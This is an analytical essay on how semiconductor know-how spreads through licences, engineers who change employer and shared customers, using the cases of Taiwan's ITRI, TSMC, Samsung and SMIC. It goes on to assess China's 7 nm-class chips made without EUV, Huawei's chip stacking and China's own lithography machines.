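A licence can transfer a whole process if the owner also trains the buyer's staff. Taiwan's chip industry started this way. In the 1970s Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), advised Taiwan's economics minister to bring in American chip technology. Pan estimated that this would take US$10 million and four years, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* The government gave the work to a new public laboratory,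 the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which signed a contract with RCA in 1976. An ITRI staff member told the Computer History Museum (2012) that the institute sent people to America to learn the technology while it built a demonstration plant in Taiwan.

RCA's technology was almost three generations behind the leading edge, by GAO's definition of a generation. *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s and the 1980s* (Huang, 2024) gives the feature size of RCA's technology as 7.5 microns, while Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts the leading edge at 3 microns. ITRI chose this technology because electronic watches could use the older chips and Taiwan already had an electronics industry that assembled and packaged products for foreign companies.

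ITRI recruited more than 30 engineers for the project, 19 of them in the first group, and sent them to four RCA sites. Separate groups studied chip design in New Jersey, manufacturing improvement in Ohio, quality checks in California and equipment management in Florida. By the end of 1977 the demonstration plant was making watch chips with a yield above 70%, which Asterisk compares with 50% at RCA's own factories. The comparison may overstate the plant's performance if RCA was making larger or more complicated chips. Even so, a team with little experience of making chips had a working factory within about two years of the contract.

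In 1980 ITRI turned the plant into a company, UMC, and gave it the instructions and some of the engineers. But the licence did not keep Taiwan up to date. Huang describes both UMC and the demonstration plant as limited by increasingly outdated technology in the early 1980s, and ITRI started its own development programme to catch up.

That programme helped when ITRI was setting up TSMC and needed a foreign partner. Morris Chang, ITRI's president, approached more than a dozen chip companies, and only Philips showed interest. Philips first asked for half of the new company in exchange for its technology. ITRI showed that it had already mastered some of that technology, and Philips settled for 27.5%, paid in cash. Asterisk reports that Philips also transferred its process technology to TSMC. Both accounts may be right, since an investor can supply both money and know-how.

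Other countries in East Asia also depended on foreign partners. In the 1950s Japan's trade ministry decided which Japanese firms could license foreign chip technology, and it forced changes that favoured those firms in 40% of the agreements submitted to it. Between 1983 and 1985, South Korea's three big electronics groups (Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai) made 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, most of them American. Japanese firms shared much less with the Koreans because they expected to compete with them.

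China tried the same approach from the 1980s and repeatedly failed to get the partners it wanted. Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation by John Minnich, who argues that until the 2010s China had too little bargaining power. Much of its demand for chips came from factories making goods for export, so foreign firms did not find access to its home market worth sharing a valuable technology for. China's market has since grown, so it has more to offer.

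Goldberg and colleagues conclude from this history that no country outside the United States has built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. But the successful followers they describe were American allies that could get foreign technology, so they had little reason to try without it. Building an industry alone would be unprecedented, but the history is weaker evidence that a large, rich country could not do it.

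IBM is now transferring chip technology to Japan, roughly as RCA did to Taiwan. Rapidus, a company that Japanese firms founded in 2022 with government support, is developing IBM's 2 nm technology for production and has sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York. It aims to start volume production in 2027. But IBM sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, so it can teach Rapidus how to build the transistors but not how to make them cheaply in volume. Rapidus is also starting at the leading edge, while ITRI started with watch chips. If Rapidus gets good yields on schedule, that will be strong evidence that a licence can let a newcomer skip several generations.

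### Engineers who change employer

When engineers change firms, they take with them much of the knowledge missing from the documents. ITRI encouraged this by aiming for 15% of its staff to leave each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s about 40% of managers at companies in the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, had worked at ITRI. Morris Chang had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he came to Taiwan, and according to the National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) he filled TSMC's ranks with American-trained managers.

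Liang Mong-song, a research director at TSMC, left in 2009 and went to work for Samsung. TSMC sued him for passing on trade secrets. In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). It also barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, which Samsung could have used to recruit more of them.

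How much Liang gave Samsung is harder to establish. CIO New Zealand's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* describes the leak as alleged, but 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple's A9 chip business* cites a DigiTimes report that the court found Liang had revealed secrets that let Samsung copy TSMC's FinFET process. The lower court had relied on outside experts who analysed both companies' processes. According to CDRinfo, Taiwan's CommonWealth magazine claimed that Liang played a key role in Samsung beating TSMC to 14/16 nm. In January 2015 Morris Chang admitted that TSMC would lose out to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. But Samsung was already a large and skilled chipmaker and might have won without him.

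Liang moved again in 2017, to SMIC. Lien and Shen, in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, reported that he was expected to help it move into FinFET production, and SMIC started making 14 nm chips two years later. This fits the idea that one experienced engineer can speed up a whole company, but SMIC was still four years behind TSMC at 14 nm, as it had been at 28 nm. Liang may have prevented the gap from widening at a harder node. The dates can't show whether he did. (Former ASML engineers have also worked on China's attempt to build its own EUV machine.)

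TSMC had already accused SMIC of taking documents. In August 2006 it sued SMIC in California, alleging that SMIC had used its secrets to make chips at 130 nm and below. LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC* quotes the complaint's charge that SMIC copied stolen information "even typographical error for typographical error". The trial began in September 2009 and the case ended in a settlement. By then SMIC had been making 130 nm chips for at least four years. A lawsuit can bring compensation, but it can't take back what a rival's engineers have learned from using the information.

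### Customers and suppliers that rivals share

A chip designer often uses more than one foundry. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 phone processor, and Qualcomm brought its experience as a designer to SMIC's 28 nm process. Seeing how the same design turns out in two factories can help a customer tell a design fault from a manufacturing fault. The customer also learns something about the foundry's yield. Goldberg and colleagues mention a contract between TSMC and the American designer Integrated Device Technology that set a minimum yield of 65% for the first 300 wafers.

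Foundries also have a commercial reason to make their processes similar. A designer pays less if many customers share the same standard process, and another foundry can win those customers by offering a similar one. SMIC, for example, reportedly designed its 28 nm process to be compatible with TSMC's.

Shared suppliers can spread skills that no single chipmaker could afford to develop. In 1979 ITRI licensed an American method of copying photomasks, the templates that carry a chip's pattern, and offered mask copying to chipmakers across Taiwan. The work grew enough that ITRI spun it off as Taiwan Mask Corporation in 1988.

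Contracts normally forbid customers and suppliers from passing on a foundry's secrets, and most of what they pass on is probably less specific, for example that a certain method works or that a certain fault usually comes from a certain step. This can still help a follower skip experiments that the leader has already run.

### How much firms learn from each other

Economists can estimate the size of these effects from how costs fall with experience. The usual measure is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. With a 20% learning rate, a company's unit cost is 20% lower after it has made two million chips than after it has made one million.

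Chipmakers keep their costs secret, so researchers infer them from prices. Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, using quarterly prices and the shipments of 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. DRAM chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so every company faced about the same price, and Irwin and Klenow could infer from market shares how the companies' costs compared. They then asked which past output best explained the fall in a company's costs: its own, that of other companies in the same country, or that of companies abroad.

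Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries using 17,089 responses to a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group. Chip designers reported what they had paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019, and the survey covers about a fifth of the wafers such companies buy. Each response gives the price, the quantity, the node and the foundry's country. The researchers first estimated how readily buyers switch suppliers when prices change. They used this to work out the cost behind each price, allowing for the possibility that a company with much to learn may sell at a low price now to gain experience and lower its costs later. They then related cost to wages, the complexity of the wafer and each country's experience.

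| | Memory chips, 1974–92 | Foundry chips, 2004–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 20% (average) | 22.3% |
| Value of one unit made by a company abroad, compared with one of your own | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Value of one unit you made at another generation | close to zero in most cases | 0.18 |

The studies agree on the learning rate despite covering different chips, decades and methods. They also agree that a company learns much more from each unit it makes than from each unit made by others, about three times as much in memory and seven times as much in foundry chips. But the rest of the world makes far more than any one company does, so in total a company may still learn more from others' production than from its own.

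The foundry study finds a large effect of foreign experience because of one pattern in the prices. When China started selling 90 nm wafers, it charged less than Taiwan and Japan, which had started earlier, and its prices then fell more slowly than theirs had. If countries learn only from their own output at the same node, China's slow price decline implies that it learned little, and the estimated learning rate is only 4.5%. The estimate rises to 12.4% if countries can also learn from their other nodes, and to 22.3% if they can learn from other countries as well, because China's low starting price then counts as learning from abroad.

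A low starting price could have other causes. Goldberg and colleagues say they can't rule out that China subsidised its foundries most heavily in their early years. But they note that other followers also entered at lower prices than the leaders, which makes a purely Chinese explanation less likely. The data are broken down by country, not by foundry, so the model treats each country as a single company. The estimate of 0.14 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.058 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.25. Foreign output could therefore help a follower hardly at all, or a quarter as much as its own output does.

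The memory study has a similar weakness. Its first method gave estimates of learning between firms that were too imprecise to use. Irwin and Klenow got the 0.32 from a simpler method, which they say would exaggerate the effect if the first method's assumptions were correct. Both studies are therefore better evidence that companies learn from each other than of how much they learn.

In the memory study, Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. This suggests that job moves were not the main channel, since engineers change employers more easily within a country than between countries. Machines and licences cross borders more easily than people do, which could explain the result.

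The studies disagree about whether experience with one generation helps with the next. In memory, it clearly helped in only two of seven cases. Seven firms entered the market at the 64K generation without having made the previous one, while five firms left. In foundry chips, a wafer made at another node was worth almost a fifth as much experience as one made at the same node. That would help a follower with a lot of 28 nm production move to finer nodes. However, the model gives experience at every other node the same value, so it can't show whether 28 nm experience helps more with 14 nm than 130 nm experience does.

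### An example: a follower with an eighth of the leader's output

Suppose a leader has made 800,000 wafers at some node and a follower has made 100,000. The learning rate is 22%, so each doubling of output multiplies unit cost by 0.78. The follower is three doublings behind, and if each firm learns only from its own wafers, the ratio of their costs is:

follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = 1 ÷ 0.78³ ≈ 2.1

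Now suppose that each firm also learns from the other's output, at a quarter of the rate that it learns from its own. The leader's experience is 800,000 + 25,000 = 825,000 wafers, and the follower's is 100,000 + 200,000 = 300,000. The leader has 2.75 times as much experience, which is about 1.46 doublings:

follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = 1 ÷ 0.78^1.46 ≈ 1.4

This illustration is not a forecast for any real company. The figure of one quarter lies between the two studies' estimates. With the foundry study's estimate of 0.14, the follower's cost would be about 1.6 times the leader's.

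Learning from others helps a follower most at the start. In the same example, a follower that had not yet sold a wafer would begin at about 1.6 times the leader's cost, because it would already have 200,000 wafers' worth of experience. Without that help, it would begin with nearly all its chips faulty, as the leader did. Later, to get within 20% of the leader's cost, the follower would need to make about 330,000 wafers with the leader's experience, compared with about 480,000 on its own.

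### Why permitted spread cannot predict denied spread

In both studies, followers could usually buy machines, license processes and work with foreign customers. The memory data end in 1992 and the foundry data in 2019, before most of the export controls. The estimates therefore show how much followers learned when most suppliers were willing to deal with them. Goldberg and colleagues likewise call learning across borders "neither automatic nor inevitable", since companies can share what they know or cut a country off.

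In their study of memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found no sign that partners in a joint venture learned more from each other than from other companies, though their data were too imprecise to settle the question. If the finding is right, a follower doesn't need a formal partnership to learn from the leader. It may be enough that both buy from the same toolmakers, serve the same customers and hire from the same pool of engineers.

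The spread of technology often depends less on the leading firm's consent than on the choices of people and companies that deal with both it and its rival. TSMC never agreed to help Samsung, but Liang chose to change jobs and Apple chose to use both foundries. A leader has little power over such choices, but a government can stop a toolmaker from selling, restrict which foreign factories its citizens work for, and make a customer choose between suppliers. If several governments do this together, learning between firms could fall well below the level in either study, though probably not to zero, because some engineers would still move and some documents would still leak.

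SMIC's four-year lag is therefore a poor predictor of its lag at nodes it has had to reach under controls. The example suggests that losing shared experience would raise a follower's costs but not necessarily stop it. TSMC's gross margin is 66.4%, so it charges, on average, about three times what its wafers cost to make. A follower whose costs were 2.1 times TSMC's could match that price and still cover its production costs without a subsidy.

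The learning curve doesn't capture the effect of losing access to a machine. The example assumes that both firms use the same process, so the follower's wafers eventually become as cheap as the leader's. A follower without EUV has to use a process with more steps, so its costs could stay higher even after it has made millions of wafers. It would also learn less from the leader, since much of what TSMC's engineers know about printing fine lines with EUV doesn't apply to DUV. No study of the years before the controls can show how much the lack of EUV adds to a follower's costs.

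## How far has China got without the most advanced tools?

SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines since 2022. Its newest process, which Huawei has used in phones since late 2025, packs transistors slightly more densely than the 6 nm process TSMC introduced in 2020. But SMIC's chips do much less work per watt than the newest foreign ones, and no public evidence shows that SMIC can make its chips at a competitive cost. China's own lithography machines are much further behind foreign machines than its chips are behind foreign chips.

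A claim that China has "reached" a node can mean that a Chinese firm has made a working chip, that it produces chips in volume, or that it does so at a competitive cost, meaning it could sell at the world price without subsidy or protection. SMIC has done the first two at 7 nm.

### From a mining chip to Huawei's phones

Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. It was the only buyer of N7+, TSMC's first process to use EUV, and among the first buyers of TSMC's 5 nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. When American rules cut off this supply, Huawei needed a Chinese foundry.

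SMIC calls its 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping N+1 chips, and the known example was a cryptocurrency-mining chip. Mining chips are small and repeat one simple circuit, so a maker can sell them even if its process still has many defects. SMIC reached volume production with N+2, which it used for Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor in late 2023 and for two later Kirin chips. It then used N+3 for the Kirin 9030 in late 2025.

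| SMIC process | First known product | Closest TSMC process | Lag behind TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 2022, mining chip | N7 (7 nm), 2018 | 4 years |
| N+2 | 2023, Kirin 9000S | N7 (7 nm), 2018 | 5 years |
| N+3 | 2025, Kirin 9030 | N6 (6 nm), 2020 | 5 years |

SMIC was four years behind TSMC at 28 nm and 14 nm, when it could still buy most of the tools it wanted. Its lag has since grown by about a year, which is within the possible error in the dates.

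The 7 nm node is a weak test of what a chipmaker can do without EUV, though, because TSMC did not use EUV for its own first 7 nm process either. SMIC was repeating what TSMC had already done with the same type of machine. N+3 is a harder test because TSMC used EUV for several layers of N6, which SMIC had to match with DUV alone.

SMIC also still relies on foreign machines. Production of Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, depends on ASML's lithography machines and on American tools from before the October 2022 controls, although Huawei says the chip itself contains nothing made in America (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). SMIC's progress therefore shows how far a chipmaker can get without EUV, but not how far one could get without imported tools.

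### How to print fine lines without EUV

Pitch measures how tightly a process packs its lines. It is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The limit of about 36 nm for an immersion DUV machine is a half-pitch, so the machine can't print lines at a pitch below about 72 nm in one exposure. The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm.

SMIC closes this gap with a form of multi-patterning called self-aligned double patterning. The fab prints a row of ridges at twice the pitch it wants. It coats them with a thin, even film and etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge. It then removes the ridges. There are two walls for every ridge, so the walls have half the pitch of the ridges, and the fab etches their pattern into the layer below. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the process using the walls as the new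 ridges, which cuts the pitch to a quarter of the original.

Ahmad and Wagner measured the pitch of several N+3 layers. Multiplying each one by two or four gives the pitch that the DUV machine had to print:

| N+3 layer | Pitch on the chip | Patterning | Pitch the machine prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | quadruple | 128 nm |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | quadruple | 130 nm |
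| Second layer of wires (M1) | 38 nm | double | 76 nm |
| Third layer of wires (M2) | 40 nm | double | 80 nm |

The M1 and M2 layers are close to the 72 nm limit. M0 couldn't use double patterning because the machine would have to print at 65 nm. The next process will be harder. Ahmad and Wagner expect a future N+4 to need an M2 pitch of about 35 nm, which would mean printing at 70 nm, so M2 would need quadruple patterning as well.

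An EUV machine has a theoretical minimum pitch of about 20 nm, so in principle it could print any of these layers in a single exposure. With DUV, every round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning steps. The walls also run in long parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires. If SMIC needed 100 more steps than TSMC, and each step left 99.9% of the chips unharmed, those steps alone would ruin about 10% of its chips.

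With this method, the width of each wire depends on the thickness of the films and the width of the original ridges, so a small error in either changes some wires more than others. In the Kirin 9030, the lowest wires alternate between about 21.5 nm and 24 nm wide.

The extra steps raise the cost of a wafer, and the lower yield then spreads that cost over fewer chips:

cost per working chip = wafer cost ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

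If the extra steps added 25% to the cost of a wafer and reduced the yield from 80% to 50%, each working chip would cost 1.25 × (80 ÷ 50) = 2 times as much. These numbers are only an illustration, because SMIC's real costs at 7 nm are not public. Most of the increase in this example comes from the lower yield, so SMIC could cut its costs a lot by raising yield with experience, even if it never got EUV.

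### What SemiAnalysis found in the Kirin 9030

SemiAnalysis bought phones containing the Kirin 9030, cut thin slices from the processor and measured them under an electron microscope. It did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. The density figures below are the number of transistors that would fit in a square millimetre, based on the size of two common circuits. The N+2 density is an estimate from its cell height and gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates).

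| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of lowest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6, entirely because its cells are shorter, since the gate pitch is the same. SMIC reduced the height partly by putting the electrical contact to the gate directly above the transistor, where N6 puts it to one side. Placing the contact there makes manufacturing harder but doesn't require finer lithography.

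The study found that the lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 chips are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake processor, which have a 36 nm pitch. This doesn't mean that SMIC is ahead, because Intel's 18A process carries power through the back of the chip, leaving more room for signal wires on the front. N+3 is also 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A uses a newer type of transistor and is much more energy-efficient.

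The Kirin 9030 is weakest in performance. Ahmad and Wagner found it similar to Android flagship phones from about three years earlier. The main processor core in Apple's M1, a laptop chip from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's best core at about the same power. Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's best core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Huawei's designs account for part of this gap. Comparing Apple's low-power core with Huawei's fastest also overstates the efficiency gap, because designers trade efficiency for speed in a phone's fastest core.

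The teardown measurements are good evidence that SMIC has a working process as dense as N6, and Huawei sells the chip in its phones, which shows that SMIC can make it in some volume. But the measurements come from a few slices through a few chips, and a teardown can't measure yield, cost or output. Every chip in a phone has already passed its tests, so the chips on sale could be identical whether the process ruins 10% of its chips or 70%.

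### How many chips SMIC can make, and at what cost

Few public estimates of SMIC's output and yield at 7 nm exist, and the best known are from 2025. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its Ascend 910C AI processor to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Kessler did not publish his calculation. Both estimates also predate SMIC's N+3 process, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

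Wafer output alone is not enough to judge China's progress, because the number of working chips also depends on yield. Suppose SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for AI processors of 8 cm², about 65 of which fit on a wafer. It would get about 3.5 million working chips a year at a yield of 45%, and about 0.7 million at 9%.

TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers how Chinese companies could reduce this problem by making smaller chips and joining several in one package. A defect rate that left only 9% of the large processors working would leave about 55% of 2 cm² chips working. Four of these chips have the same area as one large processor, and the maker can test each one before joining them. The same wafer would therefore yield about six times as much working silicon, before packaging losses. However, signals between separate chips are slower and use more power than signals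 within one chip.

SMIC can't meet demand. In July, fifteen Chinese chip companies were competing for its limited 7 nm-class capacity, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). At the end of 2020, SMIC could make 15,000 wafers a month for all its FinFET chips, and it has probably added a lot of capacity since. By comparison, TSMC's capacity at its 2 nm node alone is set to reach 100,000 wafers a month (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026).

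In 2025 Huawei used the Kirin 9030 Pro in its Mate 80 Pro phones, but a year later it put a Kirin 9030 in the cheapest Mate 90. That suggests SMIC is making more N+3 chips or has improved its yield, although Huawei might also have decided to make fewer phones or accept a lower profit on them.

SMIC's company-wide finances are a poor guide to its 7 nm production. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports a gross margin of 29.9% and a factory utilisation rate of 97.3% for the third quarter of 2026, but these figures cover all its nodes. In Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a Chinese state media report, SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributes stronger sales to AI-related demand for power-management, speciality memory and controller chips, which chipmakers usually make on older nodes. SMIC could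 therefore be losing money on every 7 nm wafer even as its overall margin rises.

SMIC can keep producing chips without matching its competitors' costs. Chinese AI companies have limited access to foreign chips, so SMIC has a captive market and is raising prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research says Beijing can also keep funding chipmakers without worrying about returns (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). Cost would matter much more if SMIC tried to sell 7 nm chips abroad, where TSMC could undercut it.

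The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT offers some evidence that multi-patterning can be profitable. It also has no EUV machines, and says its newest process uses quadruple patterning to reach a half-pitch of just under 12 nm. In the first half of 2026 it had a gross margin of nearly 85% on its main business, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Memory was scarce and expensive at the time, so the margin shows that CXMT's costs were well below the market price, but not that they were as low as Samsung's.

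Memory is also a bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. No Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and the United States bars the three main foreign makers from selling it to China. CXMT's version is reportedly in an early trial run. Huawei ships HBM that it designed itself, but does not say who makes it. A data-centre processor needs both a logic chip and memory, so China may be able to produce fewer complete processors than SMIC's 7 nm capacity suggests.

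SMIC may not be China's only 7 nm foundry for long. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, another Chinese foundry, on government orders. In August, James still described SMIC as the country's only 7 nm-class foundry, so Hua Hong has yet to show that it can produce in volume. SMIC took eighteen months to move its 28 nm process between two of its own sites, and Hua Hong will probably need at least as long to adopt the licensed processes.

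### Stacking chips instead of shrinking them

Huawei's latest approach is to stack one chip on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It first used the method in the Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in September 2026. The company claims 55% more transistors per square millimetre at the same process node, as well as large power savings, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*.

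Images of the chip help to explain the claim. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, a Chinese technology news report, describes two stacked chips of about 121 mm² each, one for computing and the other for memory. An outside analyst thinks that SMIC made the computing chip on N+3 and the memory chip on the older N+2. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower chip as mostly memory and input-output circuits.

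Huawei counts about 238 million transistors per square millimetre in its new two-layer chip, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The new figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one, so each layer averages 119 million, less than in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei also counts differently from SemiAnalysis, which gives N+3 a density of 113 million. Stacking gives Huawei more transistors in the same space and shorter wires between them, but it uses more silicon and doesn't improve SMIC's process.

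Stacking also creates new ways to lose chips. If 70% of the chips for each layer work and the maker joins them untested, both layers will work in only 49% of the stacks. Testing the chips first avoids most of that loss, but some stacks will still fail during joining. IT之家 suggests that low packaging yield may be why Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive Mate 90 phones.

Huawei's rivals can stack chips too. Huawei plans to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but Ahmad and Wagner applied the same counting method to a 2026 AMD processor, with a TSMC 2 nm chip on top of a 3 nm chip, and got 460 million. Huawei's approach still seems to have some value to others, as Downing cites a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license patents behind it.

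### China's own lithography machines

China's chipmakers rely on imported DUV machines, so the country's ability to replace those machines matters as much as SMIC's latest process. Chinese companies are working on dry DUV, immersion DUV and EUV machines.

Dry DUV machines have air instead of water between the lens and the wafer, which limits the numerical aperture to less than 1 and the half-pitch to about 48 nm at best. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, claims its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and are available more than 92% of the time. Global Times reported these figures in November 2026 without independent confirmation. If they are accurate, China has reached volume production with this older type of machine.

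SMIC needs immersion DUV machines for its 7 nm processes. China has started producing its own and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). ASML introduced immersion machines in the mid-2000s, so China is about twenty years behind by the date of first production.

Building a lithography machine does not show that it can make 7 nm chips, which requires aligning the passes of multi-patterning precisely, thousands of times a day. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, said that China announced a 193 nm machine a few years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. If the new machines only work well enough for 28 nm, they would protect China's mature-node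 factories from a cut-off but would not replace the ASML machines that SMIC uses for its finest layers.

EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

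In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited a separate prototype of an EUV light source without switching it on. This type of source fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. On its website, the company claims an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, according to a Korean news agency report by 배, *중 EUV 광원 시제품 국산화율 90%…양산까지 3~5년*.

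Power is important because EUV machines waste most of their light. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the EUV light that reaches them, and after eleven reflections only about 2% remains. A weaker source means a longer exposure for every wafer. At 15 watts, an exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250 watts, the level ASML needed for commercial production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives these figures for earlier sources:

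| Year | Light source | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ASML demonstration machines | about 10 W |
| 2012 | Cymer (US), in early ASML machines | up to 11 W |
| 2013 | Cymer | about 40 W |
| 2014 | Gigaphoton (Japan), ten-minute test | 118 W |
| 2018–19 | ASML, commercial production | 250 W class |
| 2026 | Langdao Silex, company's claim | over 15 W |

The comparison probably overstates the power of Langdao's light source relative to ASML's. ASML measures the power that reaches the point where light enters the machine's optics, while Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured it at the plasma, before any losses. Langdao's claimed 1,000-watt laser and efficiency of more than 2% support this, since they would produce about 20 watts at the plasma and noticeably less after the first mirror.

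Langdao's source is about as powerful as Cymer's was in 2012, which puts it at least fourteen years behind on power alone. Cymer and ASML took six or seven years to get from that level to 250 watts. Langdao expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, which may be possible for research or inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware expects the source to be useful only for development tools during that time. A complete machine also needs mirrors, moving stages and alignment systems that China does not yet make at the required precision.

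The experts Jo cites doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. This is compatible with the government's 2028 target, which is for a first working chip, because the experts mean commercial production. ASML had demonstration machines by 2007 and reached commercial production in 2018 or 2019, eleven or twelve years later. At the same pace from 2025, China would reach commercial production in about 2036 or 2037. It could be faster, since it knows that the design works and has people who helped to build it. But China has to develop many of the lenses, lasers and other parts that ASML could buy from the world's best suppliers.

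### Why estimates of China's lag differ

Published estimates of China's lag range from about three years to twenty, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Phone performance | Kirin 9030 and Android flagships (Ahmad and Wagner) | about 3 years |
| Phone performance | Kirin 9050 Pro and Apple (Bernstein, in IT之家) | about 3 years |
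| Logic process | SMIC N+3 and TSMC N6, by first production | about 5 years |
| Logic process | SMIC and leading chipmakers (TechInsights) | 6 years |
| EUV light source | Langdao Silex and Cymer, by power | at least 14 years |
| Immersion DUV machine | Chinese machines and ASML, by first production | about 20 years |

Phone performance gives the shortest lag because Huawei can partly make up for the weaknesses of SMIC's process with better design, a larger chip or more power. Lithography gives the longest because SMIC can use foreign machines that China cannot make. The logic process is therefore a better guide to what China can produce today, while the lithography figures are more useful for estimating what would happen if ASML stopped supplying and servicing China altogether.

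Data-centre chips fall somewhere in between, and estimates for them are less precise. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the company's individual chips were a generation behind American ones. The gap in process technology is larger. Nvidia moved its flagship AI processors from 7 nm to a 5 nm-class process with the H100 in 2022, and Chinese designers were still competing for 7 nm-class capacity four years later. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comparisons of phone performance and transistor density don't capture.

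Analysts also disagree about whether China is catching up. TechInsights' *Can't forecast?* puts SMIC six years behind in 2026, compared with four in 2023, and criticises the excitement about N+3. Part of the increase may come from when TechInsights measured the gap, because N6 was about five years old when the Kirin 9030 launched and nearly six when TechInsights wrote about it. Even so, SMIC isn't closing the gap, because it took two years to get from N+2 to N+3 while TSMC moved on to 2 nm.

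A year earlier, TechInsights analyst Dan Hutcheson was more optimistic. In *Huawei announces 5nm* (Hutcheson, 2025), he predicted that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept closing the gap by three months per node, with a new node every 21 months. He argued that copying a known solution is faster and cheaper than inventing one, and estimated that Huawei's $25 billion research budget would buy as much in China as $93 billion in the United States.

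The forecast has two problems. First, at seven quarters per node, only three or four nodes fit between mid-2025 and 2031, so gaining one quarter per node would narrow the gap by a year at most. A gap of several years would close by then only if the leading chipmakers also slowed down a lot. Second, Hutcheson based the starting point on Huawei's announcement that it had reached 5 nm. TechInsights later examined the Kirin X90, a Huawei laptop processor that press reports had described as a 5 nm chip, and found that SMIC had made it on N+2, a 7 nm process.

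Hutcheson's argument about spending is stronger, but it applies better to some costs than others. Engineers earn less in China, so the same budget pays for more of them. Imported lenses, lasers and machines cost China about as much as they cost anyone else, if it can buy them at all.

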